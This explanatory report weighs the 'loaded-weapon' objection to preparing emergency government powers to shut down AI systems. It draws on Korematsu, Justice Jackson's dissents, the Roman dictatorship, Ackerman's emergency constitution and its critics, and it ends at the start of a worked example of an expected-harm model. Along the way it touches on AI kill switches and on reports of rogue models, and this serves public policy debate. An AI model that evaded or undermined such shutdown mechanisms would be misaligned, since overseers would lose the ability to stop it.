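# The loaded-weapon argument against preparing emergency government control over AI

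## Jackson's warning, the reply to it, and the six questions between them

The loaded-weapon argument is an objection to preparing emergency government powers over artificial intelligence. Its proponents say that a government that builds the legal and technical means to shut down AI systems in a crisis also builds them for every later government, including one that would use them against its critics or companies it dislikes. The name comes from Robert H. Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice. In 1944 the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had defied the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and Jackson wrote in dissent that the principle behind the ruling "lies about like a loaded weapon". The opposing view, called the prepared-capacity argument, is that officials who face an AI crisis without a suitable power will improvise one, and that it will reach further than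 one legislators had drafted and limited beforehand.

Both arguments were current in Washington in 2026. Nonzero's *Trump's time-release AI power grab* warns that new presidential authority over large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will make executive power easier to abuse as the models improve. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill for an AI "kill switch" that July. He wanted the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has voiced both worries. In a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, he listed the growth of emergency powers through AI crises as the first of five ways AI will concentrate authority in the White House. Yet after the Commerce Department used export-control law in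 June to force two of Anthropic's models offline, he objected that the government had enormous power over such models and no coherent legal framework for using it, according to the summary of his case in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

### The order of February 1942

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. On 19 February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order reproduced in the National Archives' *Executive Order 9066*. He authorised the Secretary of War, and any commander the Secretary chose, to mark out military areas whenever they thought it "necessary or desirable", and to exclude "any or all persons" from them on whatever terms they liked. The order did not define the danger, set an end date or provide for outside review. It did not mention ancestry either, but Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the army's commander on the West Coast,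 applied it to people of Japanese descent. The army moved about 122,000 men, women and children to guarded camps inland. Nearly 70,000 of them were American citizens, and the government neither charged them nor let them appeal.

Officials put the order together in a hurry. A congressional commission later reconstructed the weeks before it in a report hosted by the National Park Service. The Justice Department was already running a narrower programme for enemy aliens (citizens of the countries at war with the United States). Between 31 January and 7 February it announced more than 130 prohibited zones around airports, dams, power plants and harbours, most of them circles of 1,000 feet or a few city blocks. West Coast politicians and newspapers wanted everyone of Japanese descent gone. Attorney General Francis Biddle opposed mass removal and told Roosevelt so over lunch on 7 February, but never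 told him it would be unconstitutional. DeWitt made his formal recommendation on 14 February. He treated the absence of any concerted action by Japanese Americans as his best evidence that they were planning it. On 17 February Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his staff outlined an executive order, and one of his generals agreed to have it drafted that night. Roosevelt signed it two days later. The military areas it authorised replaced Biddle's zones.

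The army could now issue orders but could not punish people who ignored them, so the administration went to Congress. The commission's account of this stage, the National Park Service's *Exclusion and Evacuation*, records that DeWitt wanted disobedience to be a felony, because soldiers may shoot to prevent a felony. Stimson sent the bill on 9 March, and Congress made disobedience a misdemeanour, with up to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. The bill passed without serious debate, and Roosevelt signed it on 21 March. Senator Robert Taft briefly criticised its loose wording but did not vote against it. The commission thought this step especially important because a second branch of government now supported the removal, and the Supreme Court later gave that fact great weight.

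Fred Korematsu, a US-born citizen, stayed at home in San Leandro, California, when his family went to a camp. A military order from March forbade him to leave the area, and another from May forbade him to remain there after noon on 9 May. He could obey both only by reporting to an army "assembly center". Wietelman (2019) recounts in *Disarming Jackson's (Re)Loaded Weapon* that Korematsu received five years' probation, but the authorities took him into custody in the courthouse anyway.

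The U.S. Supreme Court decided his appeal, *Korematsu v. United States*, by six votes to three on 18 December 1944. Writing for the majority, Justice Hugo Black called legal restrictions on a single racial group "immediately suspect" and said that courts must examine them with the utmost rigour. But he accepted the army's judgment that it could not quickly tell the loyal from the disloyal. He limited the ruling to exclusion from the area and declined to rule on detention in the camps. In a separate case that day, the Court found that the government had no legal authority to detain a loyal citizen because of her race.

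### What Jackson feared

Jackson's dissent is more complicated than its famous line suggests. In *A Commander's Power, A Civilian's Reason*, the law professor John Q. Barrett (2005) explains that Jackson condemned the ruling, admitted that courts cannot judge military necessity, and still refused to let civil courts enforce the order.

Jackson wanted the Court to reverse the conviction and discharge the prisoner, leaving the army to carry out its plans without the courts' help. He wrote that a commander in a threatened area must put success before legality, and that no judge can require him to be reasonable. He also thought judges could not test a commander's reasons. No court had taken any evidence on General DeWitt's claims, so the majority had relied on his own unsworn statement, and Jackson thought courts would always have to do the same.

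He then argued that the Court's opinion was more dangerous than the order itself. An unconstitutional military order, he reasoned, is unlikely to outlast the emergency, and the next commander may revoke it. But if a judicial opinion reconciles the order with the Constitution, later judges reason from that opinion, and each repetition fixes the principle more deeply in legal thinking and extends it to new purposes. A commander's overstep is "an incident" that becomes "the doctrine of the Constitution" once the Court approves it. The weapon in his metaphor is the legal principle, which lies ready for any authority with "a plausible claim of an urgent need".

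Jackson supported his warning with the Court's own recent conduct. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943) the justices had unanimously upheld a night-time curfew on Japanese Americans, and Jackson had gone along. Chief Justice Harlan Stone had written in three separate places that the ruling covered only the curfew. The next year Black cited it as a reason to uphold expulsion from home, and the justices who joined him had agreed to Stone's limits.

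Jackson was right to doubt that courts could test claims of military need. *Masquerading Behind a Facade of National Security* (2019) describes wartime documents, found in the 1980s, in which the FBI, naval intelligence and the communications regulator contradicted DeWitt. Government officials had kept those findings from the Court. A federal judge vacated Korematsu's conviction in 1984, and in 2011 the acting solicitor general acknowledged that his wartime predecessor had misled the justices. Jackson was too hopeful about orders lapsing, at least on paper. The exclusion ended with the war, but, as Wietelman notes, no president formally terminated Executive Order 9066 until Gerald Ford did in 1976.

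Applying the warning to AI extends it from a judicial precedent to statutes, staff and technical tools, and that step needs its own argument. A precedent stays in force without upkeep, and later judges can extend it through their reasoning. A legislature can repeal a statute or give it an end date, trained staff leave, and technical tools stop working unless someone maintains them. A prepared capacity is therefore less durable than the precedent Jackson described. It is worse in another respect, because whoever commands the operators can use a tool without persuading a judge. In the second strand of his warning, Jackson wrote that if the people let the war power fall into unscrupulous hands, the courts "wield no power equal to its restraint", and anyone who believes that has good reason to fear tools more than precedents.

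The same strand of the dissent also gives the other side an argument. Justice Felix Frankfurter objected that it makes no sense to deny that a reasonable war measure is constitutional. The legal scholar Eugene Rostow called the dissent "a fascinating and fantastic essay in nihilism". Charles Fairman, a scholar who defended the removal, later told Jackson that the dissent seemed to advise officials that they might have to break the Constitution to save the country. Fairman was defending a bad cause, but his complaint is close to the prepared-capacity argument, which holds that if officials will act in an emergency whatever judges think, the law should provide for it. Jackson kept to his position, though Barrett reports that he was never fully satisfied with the opinion.

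### Emergency powers that Jackson accepted

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike. No statute authorised the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Jackson's concurring opinion contains his second much-quoted warning. He wrote that the framers of the Constitution knew emergencies offer "a ready pretext for usurpation", and that one may suspect them of suspecting "that emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". This report uses "kindling" for the idea that the existence of a power encourages officials to declare the condition that unlocks it.

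As Jackson phrased it, the idea that emergency powers kindle emergencies is a guess about what eighteenth-century politicians suspected. His evidence came from more recent history. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement. Governments of every political shade used the provision, more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had all such rights suspended permanently. France and Britain also had emergency powers but remained free. Jackson attributed the difference to who controlled the powers. In France only parliament could grant them, and in Britain parliament could dismiss the ministers who used them. He concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when they are controlled by someone other than the executive who uses them.

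He also thought the United States already had a workable method. Congress could pass a standby statute, whose powers go unused until an official declares that a specified condition has arisen. In 1939 the Attorney General counted ninety-nine grants of emergency or wartime power. Jackson approved of them because the public could know their extent and the people affected could read their rights in the text. He warned legislators that no court can keep power in the hands of Congress if Congress is not "wise and timely" in a crisis.

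Both sides of the AI dispute can cite Jackson. Opponents of preparation can cite his loaded-weapon warning, the failure of the *Hirabayashi* limits, and his point that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies. Supporters can cite his approval of dormant powers that Congress grants in advance. But that approval was conditional, and a shutdown power that a president alone could trigger, renew and review would not meet the condition. Some scholars doubt that Congress can still perform the role Jackson gave it. Raw Story's *Supreme Court justice's dire 1952 warning has come true* (2026) reports legal scholar Ben Diamond's argument that President Trump's second term has fulfilled the prediction about kindling emergencies and that Congress is powerless to stop it.

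### What became of Korematsu

The Court did not disown the 1944 ruling until *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), when it upheld, by five votes to four, a ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. The dissenters likened the decision to *Korematsu*, a comparison Chief Justice John Roberts rejected. The National Constitution Center's *Did the Supreme Court just overrule the Korematsu decision?* records that he called the old ruling "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and condemned it in words from Jackson's dissent. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that the majority "redeploys the same dangerous logic", and American University Washington College of Law's *The Supreme Court's travel ban ruling* discusses that passage with approval.

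Whether overruling *Korematsu* unloaded the weapon depends on which part of the decision was the weapon. Greene, in *Is Korematsu Good Law?*, calls the overruling "empty" because Roberts never specified which of the case's several propositions the Court was giving up. According to *Masquerading Behind a Facade of National Security*, the Court repudiated mass detention by race but kept its extreme deference to the executive. *Supreme Court Errors That Persist* also raises the question of what happened to *Hirabayashi*. No American government since 1944 has relied on the precedent to intern citizens for their ancestry, but politicians have invoked it. After the attacks of September 2001, a member of the US Civil Rights Commission cited it while suggesting that another major attack could lead to the mass internment of Arab Americans.

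### The terms of the AI dispute

Emergency AI control capacity is whatever lets a government quickly restrict or stop AI systems, and it has three parts.

Order authority is an official's legal power to require that an AI system be restricted or stopped. For example, a law might let a cabinet secretary order a company to take a named model offline within the hour.

Shutdown capability is the technical means of shutting an AI system down, whoever decides to use it. An example is a company's ability to disconnect a runaway AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own) from the servers and accounts it runs on. Powerful systems run across many computers, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch turns them off, so companies are trying layers of tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut off their resources.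 The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Lieu's bill, would require certain entities to maintain such a capability.

The third part is trained staff, such as a duty team that can tell a real loss of control from a false alarm at any hour and knows which data centre to call.

Each part can exist without the others. An official may have the authority to stop a model but nobody who knows how to do it, and a company may have an effective off switch that no official has the authority to use.

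Four more terms recur in the dispute. A bounded power has written triggers, scope, duration and outside review. Executive Order 9066 had none of these features. An improvised power is one that officials take in a crisis by stretching a law passed for another purpose, or by acting without any legal authority. The holder of a power is whoever controls it at a given time, including successors nobody foresaw. Preparation means building any part of the capacity before the emergency in which it would be used.

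### The two arguments, step by step

The loaded-weapon argument runs as follows.

1. A prepared capacity outlasts the officials who create it and passes to every later holder.
2. Some later holder will want it for purposes other than containing dangerous AI.
3. The written bounds will not stop that holder.
4. The capacity will let that holder do serious harm that existing law and force did not already allow.
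5. The expected harm is greater than the expected benefit in a real AI emergency.
6. So governments should not prepare the capacity.

The prepared-capacity argument starts from the emergency instead.

1. An AI emergency that only fast government compulsion can contain is likely enough to plan for, and a prepared capacity would work in it.
2. A government without a suitable power will act anyway.
3. Its improvised power will be broader and clumsier than a bounded one.
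4. Officials who have a bounded power will use it instead of a broader one.
5. The bounds will hold well enough to keep the power from becoming the danger.
6. So governments should prepare a bounded capacity.

This second argument contains two reasons for preparing, and someone could accept either and reject the other. Step 1 is about safety, since a prepared government might stop a catastrophe that an unprepared one would not. Steps 2 to 4 are about liberty, which preparation might protect better than improvisation would.

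### Six questions of fact

The first disagreement is over *need*, meaning how likely it is that an AI emergency will arise that only fast government compulsion can contain, and whether the prepared capacity would work in it. The prepared-capacity argument holds only if such an emergency is likely enough and the capacity would work. Even a probable disaster gives no reason to prepare an order if no order could stop it or if companies would end it by themselves. Proponents of the loaded-weapon argument can admit some need and still say that preparation would do too much harm, but the greater the need, the more harm they have to show.

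*Drift* is the question of whether later holders use such powers for purposes other than the original one. The loaded-weapon argument fails if they seldom do. Its opponents can accept considerable drift as long as something else restrains the holder. Kindling makes drift harder to measure, because an official who declares an AI emergency on a thin pretext can appear to be using the power for its stated purpose.

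The question of *limits* is whether the written bounds still restrain officials when they use the power. The two arguments need opposite answers. If triggers, end dates and courts hold, a hostile successor inherits a power that is of little use for abuse. If they give way, as the limiting sentences in Stone's *Hirabayashi* opinion did, the bounded power is in practice a broad one, and its text is falsely reassuring. The comparison with *Hirabayashi* is imperfect, because judges placed those limits on their own reasoning, whereas a statute can let a separate body decide whether the power continues.

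The question about *improvisation* is whether governments without a prepared power act anyway, and more broadly than they would with one. The prepared-capacity argument needs both to be true, and 1942 looks like a case where they were. A defender of the loaded-weapon argument can deny that governments usually behave this way, or can use Jackson's reasoning that an improvised measure may be harsh but ends with the crisis because the law never absorbs it. Roosevelt's order is an awkward case for that reasoning, because Congress backed it with criminal penalties within a month and the Supreme Court approved it in less than three years. Much therefore depends on whether legislatures and courts usually ratify what officials have improvised.

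The question of *displacement*, which is easy to overlook, is whether having a bounded power makes officials use it in place of a broader one. If it doesn't, the liberty half of the prepared-capacity argument fails, because the new power only adds to the existing ones, and the loaded-weapon argument is much stronger. The two episodes from Jackson's career suggest that it doesn't. Biddle's zones were already in place when Roosevelt overrode them. Truman, as Jackson pointed out, had three statutory procedures for dealing with private industry and used none of them. But both episodes are known because they went badly enough to reach the Supreme Court, whereas an official who used a narrow power and stopped there would have left no such record.

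The last question is about *added power*, meaning how much the prepared capacity lets its holder do that existing law and force did not already allow. The loaded-weapon argument depends on that being a great deal. If a president can already use an older statute to force a company to withdraw a model, one more statute adds little danger, and its limits might even help. The prepared-capacity argument also requires some added power, since otherwise preparation would not help contain runaway systems. Its proponents have the harder task of showing that preparation adds a lot of power over those systems and little over people. That depends on engineering as well as legal drafting, because a mechanism that can stop a runaway model can also stop one that is working properly for somebody the government dislikes.

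## What constitutional theorists say about preparing emergency powers

Constitutional theorists were arguing about prepared emergency powers long before anyone wanted to shut down an AI system. They mostly considered invasions, revolts and terrorist attacks, and usually discussed the power to detain people. Much of the argument also applies to AI, because it is about how officials behave when they have an emergency power and when they lack one.

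### The Roman dictator

When the Roman republic was in grave danger, it could appoint a dictator, a magistrate who made decisions alone and punished without appeal. Niccolò Machiavelli, writing in the 1510s, thought every republic needed some office of this kind. In book I, chapter 34 of the *Discourses on Livy*, he reasoned that republics act slowly because no magistrate can do much without the others, and in a crisis their agreement can take too long. A republic with no lawful way to act fast must therefore either keep its laws and perish or break them to save itself. He thought breaking them does harm even when it works, because people get used to seeing the law broken for good ends, and later somebody uses the same excuse to break it for bad ones.

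Jackson and Machiavelli both feared that one overstep would be used to justify the next. Jackson thought the danger came from a court approving the overstep. Machiavelli thought the bad example would spread even without a court's approval, so he wanted laws in place beforehand that allowed fast action.

*The Emergency Constitution*, by the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004), describes the rules that limited the Roman dictatorship. The Senate proposed a dictatorship, and one or both of the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, chose the dictator. A consul could not choose himself, so he had good reason to resist the proposal unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months and could not renew his term. He depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. The Romans named about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and none stayed past his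 term.

That count leaves out the two best-known dictators, Sulla and Julius Caesar. The office had been unused for about 120 years when Sulla, whose army had captured Rome, revived the title in 82 BC without the time limit. Caesar later took it for life. Supporters of the loaded-weapon argument can cite this as a case of a respectable office that lay unused until a man its designers never imagined took it over. Machiavelli replied to this objection that the title had not made Caesar master of Rome, since a man with that much force behind him would have found another title. Applied to AI, his reply implies that the prepared power adds little. That is convincing about Sulla, who already held the city, but less so about a holder whose strength comes entirely from the office.

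In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter applied the Roman idea to modern democracies. He studied how Germany, France, Britain and the United States governed in wars and depressions, and concluded that democracies in serious trouble resort to something like a dictatorship and should do so knowingly. He listed eleven conditions for doing it safely, among them that a dictatorship should begin only if the constitutional order can't survive without it. The people who will hold the power must not decide when it starts or stops, and the government must plan for its end from the start. Officials must act on a legal basis, go no further than the crisis requires, make no permanent changes and answer afterwards for everything they did.

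Most of these conditions are instructions to the people Rossiter wanted to restrain. In practice, "no further than the crisis demands" means no further than the holder of the power thinks it demands. The rule that somebody else must start and stop the power is different, because it gives that person a veto. Jackson insisted on much the same thing in the steel case.

### An emergency that gets harder to renew

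Ackerman tried to build that veto into a timetable. Writing two and a half years after the attacks of September 2001, he expected more attacks on that scale, each followed by harsher permanent laws than the last. He thought four or five such attacks would devastate civil liberties by 2050. He also thought that insisting on every right all the time would not help, because frightened voters would applaud politicians who ignored the objection. He preferred to allow harsh measures briefly, chiefly detaining suspects without the evidence that criminal law requires, and to make those measures very hard to prolong.

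His scheme runs as follows.

1. The executive may declare an emergency only after an actual attack that kills large numbers of civilians and threatens more of the same.
2. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for two at most if it is not.
3. A simple majority of legislators can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
4. The next two months require 60 per cent of the vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and every further extension 80 per cent.
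5. If the emergency lapses, the majority needed to declare a new one comes down only gradually, on the same timetable, so the government cannot simply start the clock again.

Under Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator", the vote needed to extend an emergency rises over time, reaching four-fifths of the legislature after about half a year. He borrowed the idea from South Africa, whose constitution requires 60 per cent for later renewals.

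Legislators cannot judge whether to renew a power if they learn about its use only from the people using it. Bruce Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents and decide how much to publish. When the emergency ended, an opposition-led inquest would have a year to report.

Under the scheme, justice requires compensating people whom the security services seize by mistake. Because the services would pay this compensation out of their own budgets, they would also have a reason to find and release those people. The United States has compensated people poorly in the past. In 1988 Congress voted $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned. Ackerman calculates that, allowing for interest since 1945, this came to $3.36 for each day of a two-year confinement. Having to pay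 companies for mistaken shutdowns could give an agency the same incentive to correct its mistakes, but it might also make the agency hesitate to order a justified shutdown.

He gave judges a small part at first. They would not second-guess the declaration, and detainees would wait 45 to 60 days for a hearing on the evidence. Judges would mostly hear individual detainees' cases, but they would also step in if a president lost a vote and carried on regardless. They would then only need to see that the vote was, for example, 75 to 25 when the law required 80 to 20, without having to weigh secret intelligence.

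Ackerman doubted that written limits would be enough by themselves. "Lawyers are cheap", he wrote, and a president can always find good ones to stretch the wording. His example was the National Emergencies Act of 1976, in which Congress tried to control emergency declarations. The act says each house "shall meet" every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, but by 2004, according to Ackerman, neither house had ever done so. Under his proposed escalator, emergency power lapses if legislators do nothing, whereas under the 1976 act a president can renew it every year unless Congress musters the votes to stop him.

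He also anticipated the kindling objection, writing "If you build it, they will come" of officials who would use new emergency powers for middling crises. He replied that leaving emergencies to ordinary law and the courts works only for a country that seldom has them. Judges can give way during a crisis and correct their mistakes over the following decades if the next crisis is a generation away, but not if it comes within five years.

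Bruce Ackerman would allow emergency powers only after an attack has happened. He reasoned that security services always report grave threats and always mark the evidence secret, so a government that may act on a "clear and present danger" can nearly always find one. Warnings about dangerous models could be inflated in the same way. But his rule needs rethinking for AI, because an official who must wait for mass casualties cannot use the power to prevent them, and prevention is most of the reason for wanting a shutdown power.

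The other choice is whom the power affects. Ackerman separated relief, such as a quarantine after a disaster, from measures against people the government suspects of planning the next attack. He worried less about relief because a government rarely regards victims of a flood or an epidemic as political enemies. An order to stop a runaway AI system resembles relief, but the government could use the same wording to stop a model because of what its owner publishes, which would not resemble relief.

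### The objections to Ackerman's design

Two replies appeared in the same volume of the *Yale Law Journal*. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge (2004) attacked Ackerman's scheme partly on practical grounds. They said he left it unclear which powers besides detention a declaration would allow, or who would decide. They also thought the scheme was a poor fit for terrorism, which calls for dull, continuous work such as translating and collating information. A government needs narrow authority all the time for that work, but the scheme offered sweeping authority for a few months.

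Their version of the kindling argument is about what politicians are willing to say in public. They imagined terrorists killing a dozen people in a shopping mall. Most legislators might privately think this fell short of a national emergency, but none would want to tell the victims' families so. Once the law allows an emergency to be declared, declining to declare one looks like indifference. The same is true of AI, since any official who decided against declaring an AI emergency would have to answer for whatever the system did next.

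Tribe and Gudridge also discussed Jackson's loaded-weapon metaphor. They argued that to keep emergency measures from becoming precedents, one has to separate the emergency from ordinary constitutional law and then more or less forget it. They thought this was impossible and also undesirable, because remembering how officials justified a great wrong helps stop them from repeating it. They preferred to keep ordinary constitutional law in force during emergencies, and cited the Cold War cases, in which the Supreme Court struggled for nearly twenty years but gradually found workable ways to review security measures.

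David Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected to mass preventive detention itself. By January 2004 the US government had detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in its campaign against terrorism. None turned out to have had any part in al Qaeda or the September 11 attacks. Prosecutors charged three with terrorism-related crimes, and two of those were acquitted of the terrorism charges. Cole also cited the internment of Japanese Americans and the Palmer Raids of 1919 and 1920, when the Justice Department rounded up several thousand foreigners after a series of bombings and found no bombers among them. He knew of no American programme of mass preventive detention that had succeeded. He argued that a time limit would not have fixed these programmes, because their length was not what was wrong with them.

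Three of Cole's points bear on the AI dispute more closely than his main one. The first is that a power can do damage without anyone using it. The Emergency Detention Act of 1950 authorised the government to detain people it thought dangerous if the president declared an internal security emergency. No president did, and Congress repealed the act in 1971, but in the meantime the FBI treated it as a reason to keep lists of people to arrest. Its index held 26,174 names in 1954, and in the 1960s it included Martin Luther King. An escalator cannot prevent this kind of harm, because it happens in ordinary times, during preparation. A government preparing to stop AI systems would want lists of who runs powerful models and where, and would have to keep them current for years before it needed them.

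Cole also noted that, apart from holding three "enemy combatants" in military custody, the government had carried out its domestic detentions under ordinary law, mostly immigration law, without using emergency powers. A framework like Ackerman's would not have changed that. This weakens the case for displacement, because officials who already have a convenient and loosely controlled power have little reason to use a more tightly controlled one. But it also supports the prepared-capacity argument about improvisation, since a government with no detention statute stretched the laws it had.

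Cole finally argued that writing emergency detention into the constitution would set a worse precedent than any court ruling, because courts revise their rulings case by case. He denied that *Korematsu* had become the weapon Jackson predicted, saying that later lawyers had invoked it only as an example of what not to do. That was nearly right in 2004, although a member of the Civil Rights Commission had brought it up after the September 11 attacks. Cole had seen judges free eleven of his own clients held on secret evidence, and he trusted courts much more than Jackson did.

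Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, granted that his critics had found real problems but thought their alternative was worse. Without a limited emergency to declare, he argued, presidents would go on describing each attack as a war, and he did not expect the justices to stop them. This is the strongest form of the displacement claim. His first essay had explained how displacement could work, using the case of Jose Padilla, an American citizen whom President George W. Bush held in a military prison as an "enemy combatant". Ackerman argued that if Congress had passed a framework statute in the 1990s, judges would have seen the president's claim as an attempt to get round it. A limited power can thus displace a broader one even when the president would rather use the broader one, provided that a court is willing to hold the president to the limited one.

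### Acting outside the law

Oren Gross, another law professor, doubted the "assumption of separation", the belief that emergency measures can be kept separate from ordinary law. In 2003 he argued that some grave threats may call for going outside the law, even when the law makes room for emergencies. In his view, if a catastrophe requires officials to do something illegal, they should do it, say openly that it was illegal, and wait for the public's verdict. Voters, legislators or juries might ratify the act afterwards, or they might remove, sue or prosecute the official. Since nobody can know the verdict in advance, an official has reason to break the law only when the need is overwhelming.

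Gross's theory comes closer to Jackson's *Korematsu* dissent than any other. Jackson would also have let the army act without calling the act lawful, leaving the commanders to the judgment of their contemporaries and of history. The law professor Steve Vladeck illustrates the reasoning with a driver who runs a red light on the way to the emergency room. He may have done the right thing, but he still gets a ticket, and a judge who ruled that he had obeyed the law would do more damage than the driver did. Gross also filled a gap in Jackson's position, which offered no procedure for judging the army afterward and did not require it to admit to anything. Tribe and Gudridge observe that Jackson never worked out how the military could act freely without creating a precedent.

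Jackson himself did not hold to this position across the board, since in the steel case he approved of standby statutes.

Ackerman objects that lawlessness may escalate. Officials who have learned to treat lawlessness as a virtue while the public is panicking have an incentive to prolong the panic. Machiavelli's warning about bad examples raises a similar concern. The events of 1942 suggest that the public may also ratify emergency actions too easily. Congress backed Roosevelt's order within a month, through a process much like the one Gross describes, and the people the order harmed were too few and too unpopular to affect the outcome.

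Mark Tushnet's *Defending Korematsu?* (2003) argues that American officials in wartime decide under uncertainty and make predictable mistakes, and that after the war the country comes to see what they did as a violation of civil liberties. Because the country learns from this, he argued, the violations get smaller from one war to the next. He defended *Korematsu* only in a "perhaps ironic" sense, as part of how the country learned. He did not think the learning would ever be complete, because the same constitutional framework also guarantees that threats recur. Ackerman reads him as agreeing with Gross that breaking the law openly may be better than stretching it.

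This argument has some merit. By the late 1960s the Supreme Court had forbidden the government to punish people for subversive speech or mere membership of a group, both of which it had done freely in earlier emergencies, and Cole regards these rulings as real protection in the next crisis. But the rulings do not undo the harm to people already punished. Robert Pushaw argues that the mere possibility of civil rights improving afterwards cannot justify a president's gratuitous restriction of liberty. Learning from crises also takes repeated experience, and nobody has yet lived through several AI emergencies.

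Applied to AI, this position would let a government train a duty team and require companies to maintain working off switches, while giving no official the authority to order their use. In a disaster, an official would have to ask for that authority or break the law and admit it. This avoids creating a legal principle that could be abused, but it does not address the worry that whoever commands the operators could have the switches used without any legal justification.

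### If politics restrains presidents more than law does

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think most of this debate overrates law. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and later in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislators and judges defer to the executive in a crisis because they know less, move more slowly and do not want the blame. Statutes that try to restrain presidents in advance therefore tend to fail when they are needed. They think presidents still stay within limits that no court could enforce, because they need votes, allies and a reputation for telling the truth.

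Posner and Vermeule also reject the idea that crisis powers only ever accumulate. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known version of this idea in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government expands in each war or depression and then shrinks, but never to its previous size, because agencies and their beneficiaries defend what they have gained and the public gets used to it. Posner and Vermeule reply that such theories do not explain why politics could create a power but not remove it, and that some powers survive a crisis because they turned out to be useful. According to Pushaw, they also dismiss the opposite theory, a "libertarian ratchet" in which each war leaves civil liberties stronger.

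There are examples for and against Higgs's view. President Truman declared an emergency over Korea in 1950, and the Kennedy administration later used that declaration as a legal basis for its embargo on Cuba, which fits Higgs's pattern. Congress's repeal of the detention act of 1950 is a counterexample. If Higgs is broadly right, the loaded-weapon argument is stronger, because prepared powers will linger and spread. But improvised powers will linger too, which makes it harder to share Jackson's hope that an illegal order will end with the emergency.

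If Posner and Vermeule are right instead, the limits in a shutdown statute would restrain a president very little, as in the loaded-weapon argument, but so would having no statute, and refusing to pass one would hardly make anybody safer. The technical half of the objection would remain. Trained staff and working off switches add power whatever the law says, and they may add the kind that politics controls worst, because voters who never hear of a quiet order to a single company can't hold it against the president.

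If the bounds on a prepared power were unreliable, proponents of preparation would also lose their claim that it protects liberty better than an improvised one. They could still argue that preparation improves safety, since tools and staff would help in a real emergency, and they could keep any bound that works by informing the public, such as an open declaration or a recorded vote. Such bounds are a large part of Ackerman's design, although Posner and Vermeule would doubt that legislators would hold to the 80 per cent rule after a city had been destroyed.

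Political restraint failed in 1942 because West Coast politicians and newspapers were demanding the removal of Japanese Americans. Such restraint protects people whom voters care about, so it would probably defend an AI service that millions use every day, but it would help a small developer with unpopular customers much less.

### How much each side expects of the law

Proponents of the loaded-weapon argument say that a determined official will ignore the limits in a statute, so they need to explain why having no statute would stop him. The best available explanation is that he needs other people to carry out his orders. Civil servants and company lawyers obey more readily when an order cites a law, and few of them can check whether the emergency is real. On this account, a grant of power helps the official more than the attached limits hinder him.

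Proponents of preparing emergency powers make two claims that seem to conflict. They say that officials who lack legal authority will act anyway, which suggests that law does not restrain them. They also say that officials who are given a limited power will stay within its limits, which suggests that law does restrain them. Proponents can answer that most officials want legal cover and will use the most readily available power that provides it, an effect Ackerman calls "channeling". Channeling assumes an official who would rather act lawfully, so it would not restrain one who prefers a broader power because it is broader.

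These explanations are each consistent, and in all of them legal cover matters to the people who give and carry out orders. They differ on whether officials use a narrow cover for its purpose or stretch it, and reasoning alone cannot show how often each happens. The theorists have few cases to count. The longest series in the debate is the ninety Roman dictators, while Ackerman and Cole argue largely from the same few American episodes, all of which involved detaining people rather than switching anything off.

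## The trade-off as a calculation

Whether it is better to prepare a bounded power over AI systems or to prepare nothing depends heavily on how often officials would stay within the power's limits and how often a later holder would abuse it. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### The quantities and the inequality

| Letter | Meaning | Question it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance of an AI emergency in which the government uses compulsion | need |
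| d | chance that the government then keeps to the prepared power | displacement |
| h_i | total harm if the government improvises | improvisation |
| h_b | total harm under the bounded response | need (would the capacity work?) |
| q | chance that the power passes to a holder willing to abuse it | drift |
| m | chance that the limits then fail and the power gives that holder something not otherwise available | limits and added power |
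| A | harm of that abuse | added power |

"Total harm" includes the damage the AI systems do and the damage the government does to people and companies while stopping those systems. All the chances cover the same period, such as the next ten years.

If a government prepares nothing, the expected harm is the chance of a crisis multiplied by the harm of improvising, or p·h_i. If it prepares a bounded power, officials keep to that power in a crisis with chance d, and the harm is h_b. Otherwise they go beyond it, and the harm is h_i, as if nobody had prepared. The expected harm from the crisis is then p·[d·h_b + (1 − d)·h_i]. Preparing also creates a risk of abuse, which adds q·m·A. Preparing is better when the sum of these comes to less than p·h_i, which simplifies to:

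p·d·(h_i − h_b) > q·m·A

The left side is the harm the prepared power is expected to prevent, and the right side is the harm it is expected to cause. Because the whole benefit is multiplied by d, a power that officials bypass prevents nothing, however well Congress drafted it.

An abusive holder gains from the prepared power only if its limits fail and it lets him do something he otherwise couldn't, so m covers two of the six questions. If the limits fail half the time, and the power adds something in 40 per cent of those cases, m is 0.2. Posner and Vermeule, who expect legal limits to fail in a crisis, would put the chance of failure close to 1. m would then depend almost entirely on how likely the power is to add something.

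The model also assumes that an unprepared government would act. If the government would do nothing, h_i becomes the harm of leaving the crisis alone. That harm could be enormous, but it could be smaller than h_b if the companies would have contained the system themselves, in which case even a bounded intervention does more harm than good.

### A worked example

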